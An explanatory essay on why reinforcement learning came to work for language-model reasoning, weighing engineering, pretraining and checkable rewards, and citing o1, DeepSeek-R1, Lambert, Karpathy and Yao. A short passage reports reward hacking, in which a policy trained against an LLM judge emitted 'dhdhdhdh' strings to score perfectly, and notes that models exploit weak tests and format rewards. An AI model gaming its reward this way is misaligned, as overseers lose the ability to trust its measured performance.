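In 2016, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry. In his book chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert finds that the comparison fits modern language models well. RL was a small part of training at first. InstructGPT's RL run used less than 2 percent as much computing as pretraining.

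RL has since become a major part of training, and models trained this way are much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about why it started to work. Some credit the engineering, especially the methods that keep a model generally useful, while others credit the pretrained models or the checkable rewards. These explanations predict different results when only the model or only the method changes, so existing experiments can partly test them.

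### o1 and the growth of RL

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of tokens' worth, before it answers. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to use RL with checkable rewards successfully. OpenAI has kept the details of o1's training secret, so the clearest public measure of what such training can do is R1-Zero's rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024.

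Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, calls o1 the first demonstration of this kind of model and says the difference became obvious with its successor, o3, in early 2025. Raschka (2025) writes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that essentially every major developer released a reasoning model after DeepSeek-R1. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls that predictions of human-level AI within a few years spread throughout the field in early 2025, and that sentiment reversed completely in the second half of the year.

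RL's reputation grew faster than its share of computing. In May 2024, John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing was still lopsided toward pretraining. The newsletter Signal to Noise quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in January 2025 that spending on RL was "small for all players". SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report by industry analysts, said much the same that June. By December, Karpathy wrote that RL had taken over computing originally meant for pretraining. He thought most of the year's progress had come from longer RL runs on models of about the same size.

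Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, disclosed using more compute on RL for its programming model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model. Signal to Noise puts post-training at 80 percent of the compute for frontier models in general, but large developers seldom publish the split, so this figure should be treated with caution. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Outsiders can't easily check this, but if it is true, post-training alone produced about 18 months of OpenAI's gains.

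Using a lot of computing for RL doesn't make it the source of a model's abilities, because most of that computing goes to generating answers. Lambert, in his lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, reports that generating answers for the open model Olmo 3 took 5 to 14 times as much computing as updating its weights. RL also grew partly because pretraining had slowed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but that such scaling has made little progress since.

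### Most of the parts were older

Williams published REINFORCE more than thirty years before o1. Researchers had also trained agents on human judgments long before anyone applied RLHF to language models. In TAMER, from 2008, Knox and Stone fitted a model to a person's positive and negative feedback, and the agent chose its actions using that model's predictions. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied a similar idea to deep neural networks, which learned to play video games and control simulated robots from people's choices between pairs of short clips.

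RL with neural networks nevertheless had a poor reputation. In his 2018 essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Alex Irpan complained that it needed enormous amounts of experience, exploited flaws in its rewards, and could succeed or fail depending on the random seed. A timeline in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, lists "doubt of RL" under 2023, the year before o1 was released.

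Rewarding a language model for reasoning that reaches the right answer wasn't new either. Lambert traces it to STaR, a method from 2022. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem. A program keeps the attempts with correct answers, the model trains on them as if they were examples written by people, and the cycle repeats.

This is close to a policy gradient. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, wrong answers contribute nothing, so

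E[R · ∇ log π(y | x)] = P · E[∇ log π(y | x) | y is correct]

where P is the probability of a correct answer. The average on the right is the direction in which the weights move when the model imitates its own correct answers. The main practical difference is that STaR trains on a whole set of saved answers before it samples new ones.

Later methods came closer to current practice. TRICE, from 2023, also trained models on reasoning that led to known answers, but chose and weighted the attempts with a more elaborate statistical method. Quiet-STaR had the model generate extra tokens before it answered. VinePPO, from 2024, used a version of PPO with a reward of 1 or 0 on GSM8K and MATH. By the time OpenAI released o1, published work already contained the algorithm, the reward and the idea of training on reasoning.

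### The case for engineering

Lambert argues that the innovation was largely in applying reinforcement learning to language models while keeping their general capabilities, rather than in the idea itself. He calls updating a model according to whether its answer is correct "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning". He says earlier methods either did not scale as far as DeepSeek-R1's or improved mathematics and programming but reduced overall performance. Tülu 3, which he helped to develop, was trained with rewards for correct answers and maintained its scores on a broad set of tests.

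In his lecture, he explains somewhat differently why RL works now. He attributes it to more stable training, better pretrained models, and the clean rewards available in mathematics and programming, but does not list the preservation of general capabilities. The two explanations can both be right if stable training and clean rewards explain why a model gets better at mathematics, and preserving its general capabilities explains why it is still a useful assistant afterwards.

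The best evidence for Lambert's claim would be a system that learned its new task well but lost general ability, followed by a method that prevented that loss without giving up the new skill. InstructGPT fits, since replay restored most of the benchmark performance it had lost under PPO. There is less evidence for reasoning. Lambert does not report how much general ability was lost with STaR, TRICE or VinePPO.

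The history of the KL penalty also fits his claim poorly. Lambert reports that most developers dropped it when they trained models on single mathematics questions with checkable rewards. It is now returning in long tasks with many steps, where the answers often come from an older copy of the policy, and he gives Cursor's Composer 2 as an example. Developers are bringing it back for stability, not to preserve old skills.

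### The case for pretraining

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, gives most of the credit to pretraining. In *The Second Half* (2025), he divides RL into the algorithm, the environment the agent acts in, and the priors, which are what the agent knows before RL begins. For decades, researchers concentrated on algorithms. OpenAI then tried to build better environments by turning games, websites and other software into places where agents could practise. Its agents made great progress on the video game Dota, but their skills did not transfer to other domains, and they never came close to using a computer for ordinary tasks. Yao thinks the agents lacked the general knowledge that pretraining on text provides.

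Karpathy worked on one of these projects, an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In Patel's *AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview, he says the project came much too early. An agent that presses keys more or less at random almost never earns a reward, so it uses a lot of computing and learns nothing. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model.

Yao found that a pretrained model was not enough by itself. In 2019, he used GPT-2 to build an agent for text-based games. It needed millions of RL steps to improve at one game, and what it learned did not transfer to new games. People do better at a new game partly because they can think before they act. They might reason that a dungeon is dangerous and that a locked chest could contain a weapon. Yao therefore came to see reasoning as a kind of action the agent should be able to choose.

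In classical RL, adding reasoning looks like a mistake. Yao imagines two boxes, one of which contains a million dollars, so a random choice is worth $500,000 on average. With infinitely many empty boxes added, a random choice is worth nothing. Thoughts resemble the empty boxes because there is no limit to their number and they earn no reward. A prior helps because the choice is no longer random. If an agent gives the right box a probability of 0.3, it can expect $300,000 however many empty boxes there are.

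Yao admits that he can't fully explain why reasoning generalizes so well. But he writes that once an agent has a good prior and can reason, the algorithm "might be the most trivial part".

*General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (2025) questions whether pretraining is a good starting point for RL. It suggests that a model can predict text from correlations between tokens without learning the reasoning that produced the text, and that RL may not easily correct this. It cites DeepMind's Go programs as a precedent. AlphaGo learned from human games before RL and remained weaker than AlphaZero, which used RL from scratch.

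Learning from scratch is much easier in Go than in language, however. Two equally bad players still produce a winner, so a program that plays against itself gets useful rewards from its first game. Ranzato and colleagues found that a randomly initialized text generator earns almost no useful rewards. Pretraining may limit what RL can eventually achieve, but so far RL on language has depended on it.

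### Whether RLHF made ChatGPT succeed

A similar argument had already taken place over ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) partly to answer people who thought his work had sped up AI development. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well. One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of investment in AI research.

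Christiano answered that the underlying models had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on which OpenAI built ChatGPT. He had also seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences between two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which used supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was an easily accessible chatbot and most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

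The critic later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in Bing in early 2023, which the critic considered far less viable as a product than ChatGPT. Another commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. A further reply noted that average scores on benign tests are a poor guide to how a model behaves when users try to make it misbehave. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the text-davinci comparison. But Sydney is weak evidence, because the claim that it was trained without RLHF was a guess, and its web search gave users another way to manipulate it.

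Schulman's account lies between these views. He told Patel that someone who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might have made a model decently close to ChatGPT without RL. One round of training on human-written answers would probably not have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to match such answers perfectly. People would have had to edit the model's own answers over several rounds, which he described as "a bit more like RL". This suggests that training on the model's own answers mattered more than the particular algorithm.

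Schulman also said that GPT-4 improved by about 100 Elo points after its release, and that most of the gain came from post-training, which includes better data as well as RL. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and a 100-point lead means that people prefer the newer model about 64 percent of the time. Post-training therefore did more than slightly adjust the model's style, but this figure does not separate the effect of RL from that of the other changes.

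Christiano's own experience is further evidence that the starting model was important. In mid-2017, he and Alec Radford tried RLHF on a language model with an older recurrent design, and the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Two years later, their OpenAI colleagues reported large gains with GPT-2. Christiano also expected more ambitious methods, in which models debate each other or split a problem into parts, to become interesting with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude.

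### Changing the model or the method

Each experiment in the table keeps one part of the training the same and changes another. In order, the experiments are by Shi and colleagues, Khatri and colleagues, the *DAPO* team, and Sun and colleagues.

| Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and the mathematics problems | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15 or 57 percent on AMC 2023 after RL |
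| ScaleRL recipe | 8B model or Llama-4 Scout | Estimated ceiling of 0.61 or 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Plain GRPO or *DAPO* | 30 or 50 percent on AIME 2024 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the factory puzzles | Pass-or-fail reward alone or partial credit first | No progress or all 100 test puzzles solved |

The experiments that changed the model support Yao's view. The Qwen model has less than a fifth as many parameters as the Llama model, but its specialized training in mathematics gave it a large advantage. Some of that advantage existed before RL, so the gap between the final scores overstates how much more RL improved the Qwen model.

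The experiments that changed the method but kept the model fixed show that engineering can matter just as much. *DAPO*'s changes added 20 percentage points, and training on the puzzles succeeded only with partial credit. However, these changes helped the model learn the new task and were not designed to preserve its other abilities, so they support a broader engineering explanation than Lambert's.

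Another useful test is whether an old algorithm works on a new model. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project that reproduced R1-Zero's approach in February 2025, used ordinary PPO with simple rewards and no KL penalty. Its settings made the algorithm even more traditional than the name PPO suggests. PPO usually calculates a token's advantage as

A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

Here δ_t is the immediate reward plus γ times the value network's next prediction, minus its current prediction. γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and λ controls how much the calculation relies on the network's predictions instead of the actual result.

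Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO with both γ and λ set to 1. With these settings, the advantage at any point in an answer is the final reward minus the value network's prediction at that point, because the later predictions cancel. For example, if the network predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 at three successive points and the answer then earns a reward of 1, the changes are +0.2, +0.3 and +0.2, so the advantage at the first point is their sum, 0.7. Apart from clipping, the method is REINFORCE with a baseline that changes as the answer develops. Its success is good evidence that reasoning models did not depend on a new algorithm.

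Pretraining and engineering aren't entirely separate explanations, though, because developers now engineer part of pretraining with RL in mind. Yao describes priors as something developers can obtain in a way unrelated to RL, but Lambert says in his lecture that the amount of mathematics and code in the later part of pretraining limits what RL can achieve. He cites MiMo-7B, for which Xiaomi adjusted the mix of pretraining data in three stages. After RL, the model outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and programming tests.

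### Longer training on better rewards

In his 2025 review, Karpathy gives more credit to the reward. He describes supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as short stages that need relatively little computing. Checkable rewards are much harder to exploit, so developers can train against them for longer. He calls them "non-gameable", which is too strong, since models can also exploit weak tests and format rewards.

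In the interview with Patel, Karpathy gives an example of what can go wrong when another language model scores the answers. A policy's reward suddenly became perfect, so it seemed to have learned to solve every mathematics problem. In fact, its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that happened to get full marks from the judge. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the policy may then find another. Karpathy estimates that training against a model judge may work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

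DeepSeek's experience supports the general point, though not his exact numbers. DeepSeek limited R1's training against reward models to 400 steps, whereas R1-Zero kept improving over thousands of steps on rule-based rewards.

Karpathy calls RL "terrible" but says everything before it was much worse. A model may take several wrong turns before reaching the right answer, and RL then makes those wrong turns more likely along with the useful steps. He compares this to sucking supervision through a straw. Averaging over many attempts reduces the problem but requires a lot of sampling. On his account, RL is a crude method that became valuable once developers had capable models and rewards that stayed reliable over long training.

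Once one model has learned to reason this way, others can learn it by imitation. Lambert's lecture cites OpenThinker3-7B, which became a strong reasoning model through imitation alone. It trained on 1.2 million examples with reasoning generated by QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model. RL may therefore matter most for finding effective ways to reason, since imitation can then transfer them to other models.

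### How quickly others reproduced o1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months after o1-preview. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a report on its own reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, the same day. Open-Reasoner-Zero followed in February with public code, data and weights. Lambert calls R1 a surprisingly fast replication.

This makes it unlikely that o1 depended on an idea or technique that was very hard to rediscover. It is weaker evidence that engineering was unimportant, because DeepSeek already had a strong pretrained model and had published GRPO before o1 appeared. o1 also showed other developers that large-scale RL on reasoning was worth paying for, which made investing in it much less risky.

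Reproducing the main effect was easier than building a reliable recipe. The *DAPO* team's first attempt with plain GRPO fell well short of DeepSeek's result on the same pretrained model. Lambert says that open projects quickly reproduced the basics, but that developers experimented considerably before settling on choices such as the 32-bit final layer and the CISPO loss, which had appeared early.

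Schulman says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, two years before o1-preview. OpenAI already had experienced RL researchers, so if it had lacked only a strong pretrained model, o1 could have come sooner. GPT-4 may still not have been good enough, though. Lambert says several sources suggest that RL for reasoning became practical only with leading models from about 2024. Without experiments on the older models, the delay could be explained either by GPT-4's limited ability or by the time needed to develop the training.

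### Weak gains or lost abilities

According to Lambert, earlier systems did not become today's reasoning models because their methods did not scale or their overall performance suffered. For RL on text before 2022, weak gains were the more obvious problem. In the translation experiment by Choshen and colleagues, for example, a meaningful reward helped barely more than a constant one.

The history of GRPO supports the same conclusion. In 2024, it raised the MATH score of a small DeepSeek model by only about five points, and there was no sign that forgetting limited the gain. About a year later, R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME with the same algorithm. GRPO itself can't account for the difference. The tests were different, and DeepSeek had also changed the model, the reward and the length of training.

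R1-Zero also achieved its gains with little protection for its other abilities, because its KL penalty was weak and its reference model kept changing. DeepSeek needed R1's extra training stages to produce a general assistant with this approach.

Lambert's claim is therefore more convincing about R1 than about R1-Zero. RL could improve the model's reasoning without many of the methods for preserving and restoring general abilities, but developers needed those methods to make a model that most people would want to use.

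### Preservation as a discovery

Another objection to treating preservation as an engineering achievement comes from the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. Their results suggest that models trained with RL forget little even without added safeguards, mainly because they learn from their own answers. REINFORCE has required this since 1992, because its formula averages over answers from the current policy. If learning from its own answers is what protects a model's old abilities, the textbook algorithm already included one of the most useful methods for preserving them.

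This protection matters especially when developers reuse the same problems. In his chapter, Lambert says instruction tuning usually makes one or two passes over its data, while RL with checkable rewards can make hundreds or thousands of passes over a small set. Imitating stored solutions that many times would probably cause the kind of forgetting seen with Self-SFT.

At first, nobody seems to have chosen RL to preserve general capabilities. OpenAI wanted to train models on human preferences, and developers of reasoning models wanted more correct answers. The clearest experiments on why RL forgets less appeared in 2025, when reasoning models were already in wide use, so this advantage was partly discovered in a method that people were using for other reasons.

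General capabilities may also survive partly because of the pretrained models themselves. Karpathy told Patel that InstructGPT had amazed him because a little fine-tuning on conversations could turn a text predictor into an assistant that kept its knowledge. He was describing imitation, not RL, and he overstated how completely the model kept its abilities, since InstructGPT did worse on some benchmarks. But he was right that it kept most of its knowledge despite such a large change in behaviour.

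InstructGPT is also the strongest reason not to rely on this natural protection. Its benchmark scores fell even though PPO trained it on its own answers and included a KL penalty. Its reward encouraged a general change in how it answered customers, whereas the reward from a mathematics checker depends little on style. This difference may explain why InstructGPT lost more capability than the later reasoning models, but nobody has repeated the experiment with only the reward changed.

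Learning several difficult skills in a row can also overcome the protection against forgetting, as it did in the tests by Luo and colleagues. Training on a single reasoning task can preserve much of what a model could already do with little deliberate effort, but developers who want one model to learn many skills still have to plan for forgetting.
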